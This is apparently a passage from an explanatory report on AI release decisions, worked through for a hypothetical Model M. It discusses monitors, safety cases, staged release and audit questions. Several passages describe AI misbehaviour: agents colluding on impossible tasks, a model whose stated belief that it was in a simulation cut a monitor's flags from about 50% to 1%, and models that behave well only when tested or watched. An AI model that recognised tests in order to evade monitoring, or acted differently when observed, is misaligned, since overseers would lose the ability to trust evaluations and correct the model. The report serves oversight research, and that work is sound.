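With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7, and only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer could not have predicted the teams' results from the single agents' results, or the gaps on one task from the gaps on the other.

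The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been that each agent kept to its own part. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Across all models, single agents' 24-point advantage fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. This explanation fit the news task less well. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification. Holmstrom and Milgrom had derived a similar principle for human workers, that each task should be one person's responsibility. The study covered only Claude models on tasks that forced a trade-off, so its figures may not apply to Model M, but they are a good reason to test Model M in teams.

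### What a developer can do about the gaps

The simplest remedy is to list every dimension that matters and count "not tested" as a fail. The developer could then not release Model M for use in teams, but could still release it with that use switched off. This rule doesn't cover dimensions that nobody lists. A developer may also be tempted to run a quick, weak test just to avoid an automatic fail. Where no adequate test exists, the developer must either hold the model back indefinitely or make an exception.

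Another option is to reserve part of the acceptable total risk for unknown flaws. Suppose the developer will accept a 2% chance of a serious flaw and sets aside half of that for flaws it hasn't thought of. The combined chance of the known flaws must then be less than 1%, and Model M's 0.4% meets that limit. But if the true chance of an unlisted flaw is 5%, no result on the listed ones can justify release. Raising the threshold on existing scores from 0.60 to 0.70 would not create such a reserve, because a model with 0.95 on every measured dimension would still pass even if it would score 0.20 on an untested one.

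Failures that testers have already recorded can help to set the size of the reserve. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. If testers have recorded N failures, and n₁ types of failure have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about

n₁ / N.

To see why, imagine that any one of the N failures had come last. Its type would have been new only if no other failure shared it, which is true of n₁ of them. Suppose a trial of Model M produces 200 minor failures of 30 types, 12 of which occur once. The next failure then has about a 6% chance (12/200) of being a new type. If the model fails on one task in 1,000, it would produce about 60 failures of new types per million tasks.

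The Good-Turing estimate depends on how the failures are sorted into types. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven test runs. Three occurred in one run each, and the fourth occurred in four runs. If each incident is its own type, the estimated chance that the next run with an incident would reveal a new type is 3/7, or 43%. If all seven runs show the same type, the estimate is zero. Anthropic traces the incidents it has studied in depth to two known problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. The estimate also assumes that future failures will come from the same conditions as past ones, and it does not measure how serious a new type would be.

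A more direct approach is to search for hazards before choosing tests. Chemical engineers go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if each condition were absent, greater, reversed or otherwise different from the plan. Evaluators using this method on a test with one agent, no internet access and a solvable task would try many agents, open access and an impossible task. All three occurred in OpenAI's incident. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. These hazards are easier to identify after the incident, but Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks and teams of agents to its own tests.

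Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. If one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 25 in total, of which the two teams found 23 and missed two. The true number will be higher if both teams overlook the same kinds of hazard.

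Releasing in stages limits the damage from failures that the search misses. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that OpenAI also slowed its testing. For Model M, a first stage of 100,000 tasks would almost certainly include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. It would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, even though the rarer failure could be the catastrophic one.

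Someone also has to notice the failure, and a monitor can miss it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had stated in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Model M's developer should therefore have people read a random sample of transcripts at each stage, including ones that the monitor passed. The developer should also keep team use switched off at first, because a clean record from single copies would not show how a team behaves.

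## A full procedure, worked through for one model

The same evidence about Model M has so far produced opposite verdicts on general release.

| Rule | Result for Model M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Lowest score 0.55, threshold 0.60 | Do not release |
| Average | 0.83, threshold 0.75 | Release |
| Bayesian updating, independent suites | 0.4% chance of a flaw, threshold about 2% | Release |
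| Bayesian updating, shared blind spot | 11% chance of a flaw, same threshold | Do not release |
| Safety case | The claim about the monitor is false | Do not release |

A developer can use different rules from this set for different parts of the decision. Probability is suited to combining several pieces of evidence about one claim, the minimum rule to handling separate harm pathways, and scoring to choosing among options that are already acceptable.

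### Designs that already combine rules

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers still have little guidance on how to use evaluation results in a risk model. Most existing designs apply vetoes first and only then let good results make up for bad ones. Ahn's *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (November 2026) proposes ruling out any use of AI with an unacceptable feature, such as a serious violation of rights, before scoring the remaining options on performance, fairness and cost. If nobody has the data to judge a feature, it counts as "undetermined" and holds up approval. The paper includes no implementation or data.

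*EnterpriseVal* (2026) has a similar rule for companies such as banks. Every metric has to pass at the cautious end of its confidence interval. A model that falls between approval and rejection can be deployed conditionally, with extra review or a narrower scope and a deadline for meeting the full standard. *ProdPilot* (2026), a tool that checks whether software projects are ready to go live, runs a probability model last. This model can block a project but can't approve one that failed the earlier rules.

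There is little evidence yet that adding vetoes improves predictions. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tested a geometric mean with vetoes on 12 configurations of AI agents, of which 4 passed a later exam and 8 failed. The score ranked the passing configuration above the failing one in 98% of the 32 possible pairs, compared with a reported 97% without the vetoes and 94% for a plain average. The one-point difference between the results with and without vetoes is less than one pair. In the published scores, the vetoes never changed a score, because every vetoed configuration was already below the cap that a veto imposes. Recalculating the plain average's result from the same scores gives 97%, not 94%.

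The best-tested design is the release gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, October 2026). It is designed for systems that answer questions from a company's documents, and an IT consulting firm uses it with clients. The gate has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. One critical failure blocks the new version, and the gate never promotes a version with missing evidence. A statistical check estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below the old one's. In the stricter of two settings, a probability of 40% sends the version to manual review and 80% blocks it.

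Zeloni and colleagues tested this check on simulated data, with 20 to 200 cases per version. When the new version was truly 5 points worse, a simple comparison of pass rates promoted it 29% to 42% of the time, depending on the number of cases. The stricter setting reduced that to 22% to 35%, but it also held back 24% to 49% of versions that were no worse than before. The more lenient setting sometimes did no better than the simple comparison. The statistical check therefore helps, but it doesn't replace the need for more test cases.

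The AI judges that such a gate relies on were also tested. A cheap judge rated a well-supported answer above a badly supported one only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, although its output was always well formed and its explanations plausible. A stronger judge did so 78% of the time. Nobody has yet validated the gate from start to finish.

### 1. List the pathways and fix the bars

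Before testing, Model M's developer lists five harm pathways. The model might give users serious help in causing harm, or help them towards building a biological weapon. It might commit violations that nobody catches, or do great damage through an ordinary mistake. Several copies working together might cause harm that one copy would not.

The developer then sets the limits that each release option has to meet. It starts from the earlier Bayesian thresholds of about 2% for general release and 5.7% for restricted release, and reserves half of each for flaws that nobody has listed.

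| Bar | General release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw on any one pathway | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Sum over all listed pathways | 1% | 2.8% |
| Violations that get past every safeguard, per million tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A model has a serious flaw if it misbehaves on more than 1% of tasks. The developer also limits violations because a model without a serious flaw can still commit too many. The developer expects a flaw in biology to do twenty times as much harm as one elsewhere, so for biology it divides both single-pathway bars by twenty and multiplies each chance by twenty in the sum.

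The developer also fixes its rule for retests and the weights it will use in step 5, and gives a dated copy to someone outside the release team. Any pathway without a test counts as a fail.

### 2. Combine the evidence within each pathway

After the three clean suites, the chance of a flaw on the violations pathway is still 11%, and more suites of the same kind would hardly lower it. The developer therefore has Model M do 400 ordinary tasks inside the company, with a monitor that catches 82% of violations. Suppose the monitor finds none. A flawed model that behaved well only in tests would go undetected about 1% of the time, so the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.1%.

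The same 400 tasks limit the violation rate p. At the 95% upper limit,

(1 − 0.82p)^400 = 0.05, and so p ≈ 0.9%.

The developer uses this limit because the model may have recognized the test suites. But the trial is also a deployment, and with an 11% chance of a flaw, Model M would not qualify even for restricted release. The developer should therefore keep the model away from important systems and have a person approve anything irreversible. However, tighter controls may make the model more likely to recognize the trial as a test.

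Shared causes matter for misuse too. Suppose there is a 2% prior chance of a serious hole in the safeguards, and an internal team and an outside team would each miss it 20% of the time. If their misses were independent, two clean reports would lower the chance to 0.08%. But if both teams start from the same published jailbreaks, and one hole in ten escapes both of them for that reason, the chance is about 0.3%.

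Suppose similar calculations for the other two tested pathways give 0.02% for biology, mainly because the model lacks the necessary skills, and 0.1% for ordinary mistakes. Nobody has tested teams of copies of the model.

### 3. Count only valid offsets

At the 0.9% limit, about 1,640 violations per million tasks would get past the monitor, well over the bar of 1,000.

Human approval of irreversible actions counts as an offset, unlike better refusals. If reviewers catch 60% of what the monitor misses, about 660 per million would remain. If they catch 50%, the low end of the interval, about 820 would remain, which still meets the bar. *EnterpriseVal* helps keep such a control from being eroded. Its formula for a system's value includes the expected loss from errors that reviewers miss, so anyone proposing to shorten review to save time has to count the added risk.

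The developer deals with the untested pathway by switching off team use. Customers could still connect several copies themselves, so the developer has to forbid this and check the usage logs.

### 4. Require every pathway to pass, then check the sum

| Pathway | Chance of a serious flaw | Counted in the sum | General release | Restricted release with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with serious harm | 0.3% | 0.3% | Pass | Pass |
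| Help towards a biological weapon | 0.02% | 0.4% | Pass | Pass |
| Violations nobody catches | 0.1% | 0.1% | Fail, 1,640 per million | Pass, at most 820 per million |
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.1% | 0.1% | Pass | Pass |
| Teams of copies | Not tested | None | Switched off | Switched off |
| Sum | | 0.9% | Pass | Pass |

General release fails because of the monitor, as it did under the minimum rule. Restricted release passes, even though the monitor is no better, because human approval covers part of what the monitor misses.

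Checking the sum can reveal a problem that separate limits miss. Four pathways with a 0.4% chance each would all meet the general-release bar of 0.5%, but their sum of 1.6% would exceed the 1% limit. Adding the figures is valid even if the flaws have a common cause, because expected losses add regardless of how the events depend on one another.

### 5. Score the options that remain

The developer can now choose between a restricted release and a delay, using the weights it fixed in step 1. Both options last the 60 days the developer allows for repairing the monitor. On the scales, general release would score 1 for benefit and 0 for harm avoided.

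| Criterion | Weight | Restricted release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Harm avoided | 0.3 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Evidence about real use | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Low running cost | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total | | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Restricted release scores highest. Delay would score higher only if the developer raised the weight on harm avoided above about 71% and cut the other weights in proportion.

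Sometimes the people who have to approve a release can't agree on any one option. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, April 2026) shows how to find a mix of options that all of them accept, such as sending part of the traffic to one model and the rest to another. In one of the paper's examples, each of three stakeholders scores three options and has a minimum standard.

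| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mix of 25%, 60% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

At least one stakeholder rejects each option on its own, but all three accept the mix. The stakeholders don't have to reveal their scores. The algorithm proposes a mix, and each stakeholder accepts or rejects it. When someone rejects it, the algorithm tries other mixes on that person until it finds the limit of what they would accept, then proposes a new mix that stays within every limit found so far. If no mix can work, the algorithm proves this, and the developer knows that it needs safer options instead of more negotiation.

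Choo and colleagues proved that the method works but did not test it on real decisions. They assume that people answer consistently and care only about the average result. The second assumption makes the method risky for safety limits. If the developer sent 60% of tasks to Model M and the rest to an older model that let no violations through, the average would be about 980 violations per million, which would meet the limit, but Model M would be no safer for the customers who got it. Mixing models is therefore a good way to settle preferences only when each model is acceptable on its own.

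### 6. Write the argument, with its gaps

The developer then writes a short safety case for the winning option. Its top claim is that releasing Model M to vetted users for 60 days, with human approval of irreversible actions and no team use, does not pose an unacceptable risk. The calculations above support this claim, but the safety case also has to list what they leave out. The planted violations may be easier to catch than real ones. The 50% chance that a flawed model recognizes the suites and the 0.02% for biology are both guesses.

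The developer should record dissent in the same document. For example, if one reviewer thinks the internal trial looked like a test because of its cautious permissions and constant approvals, the developer should either answer the objection or explain why it is going ahead anyway.

Readers also need to see some of the raw inputs and outputs. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the safety chapter of the European code described earlier, asks for at least five random samples of them from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to estimate a rate, but they can reveal an unrealistic task or a careless grader.

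### 7. Set conditions that reverse the decision

The code also requires a developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The developer must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gets new tools or a new use, if there is a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, or if new findings undermine the tests.

Model M's developer attaches an action to each condition:

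- If audits show that reviewers approve actions without reading them, vetted users lose access until the developer fixes the review.
- If staff find evidence that Model M behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching, the developer withdraws the model and repeats step 2.
- If someone publishes a jailbreak that works, the developer recalculates the misuse pathway before it admits more users.
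- If the monitor doesn't catch 90% of a fresh set of planted violations within 60 days, the release ends.

Staff also read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from customers' work, a check that doesn't depend on planted violations. If violations were escaping every safeguard at the limit of 1,000 per million, staff would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they find one, the developer pauses the release and recalculates.

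### The verdict, and the assumption that would change it

Under the full procedure, the developer rejects general release and approves a 60-day restricted release with human approval and no team use. This decision depends most on the assumption that a flawed model that recognized the test suites would not also realize that someone was watching its internal work. The table shows the results if the developer assigns some probability to the model realizing both.

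| Chance that it also behaves well throughout the internal work | Chance of a flaw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | Restricted release |
| 5% | 0.7% | Restricted release |
| 20% | 2.5% | Delay |
| 50% | 5.9% | Delay |

The verdict changes at about 11%. Other inputs would have to change more to alter it. For example, the chance of a biological flaw would have to be nearly four times as high to rule out restricted release, and the chance of a hole in the misuse safeguards would have to be more than five times as high.

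The margin for general release is much smaller. A monitor that caught 90% of violations would let about 910 per million through, which meets the bar. But if the chance in the table were above about 0.7%, the sum would exceed 1%. General release therefore requires both a repaired monitor and the record from vetted customers, whose work should look less like a test.

### What it costs, and when a simpler rule will do

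The procedure takes a lot of work. Reading 3,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about 80 working days. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that realistic evaluations are often slow and costly, especially when they need many qualified participants. Nobody has compared releases decided this way with releases decided by a committee's overall judgment, so the procedure is supported only by the arguments for its parts.

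A developer often doesn't need the full procedure. If a pathway fails and has no valid offset, the minimum rule is enough to decide, so the developer could have ruled out general release of Model M on the day the monitor's result came in. If several versions of a model all pass every threshold by a wide margin, an average is enough to choose between them. A small update to a model that has already been through the procedure may need only a check that nothing relevant has changed. The European code similarly drops its six-monthly report updates for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The full procedure is worth the effort when results conflict and a mistake could do great harm.

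### Questions for auditing someone else's decision

An auditor should check the reasoning separately from the evidence, because a developer can present its results clearly and still draw too strong a conclusion from them. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly but had several weak steps in its reasoning. METR disagreed most about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which affects how much evidence a clean result provides. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low".

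It also helps to find out who had the authority to request an external review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August 2026 report but had not.

| Question | Sign of an error in the documents |
|---|---|
| Did the developer set its limits before it saw the results? | The limits first appear in the same document as the scores, or changed shortly before release |
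| Did it look for risks it had no test for? | Every listed risk has a test, and nothing says "not tested" |
| Could one cause explain several good results? | The developer cites many clean tests but doesn't discuss evaluation awareness or a shared AI judge |
| Does each offset act on the pathway that failed? | The text answers a failure with a strength elsewhere, or with an improvement over the previous model |
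| Did a total hide a bad result? | There is an overall rating but no list of the lowest results |
| Did the developer test the system it released? | The tests used different safeguards, tools or numbers of copies |
| Did anyone disagree? | The documents record no dissent, or only the developer's summary of it |
| What would reverse the decision? | Exceptions have no end date, and no condition has an action attached |
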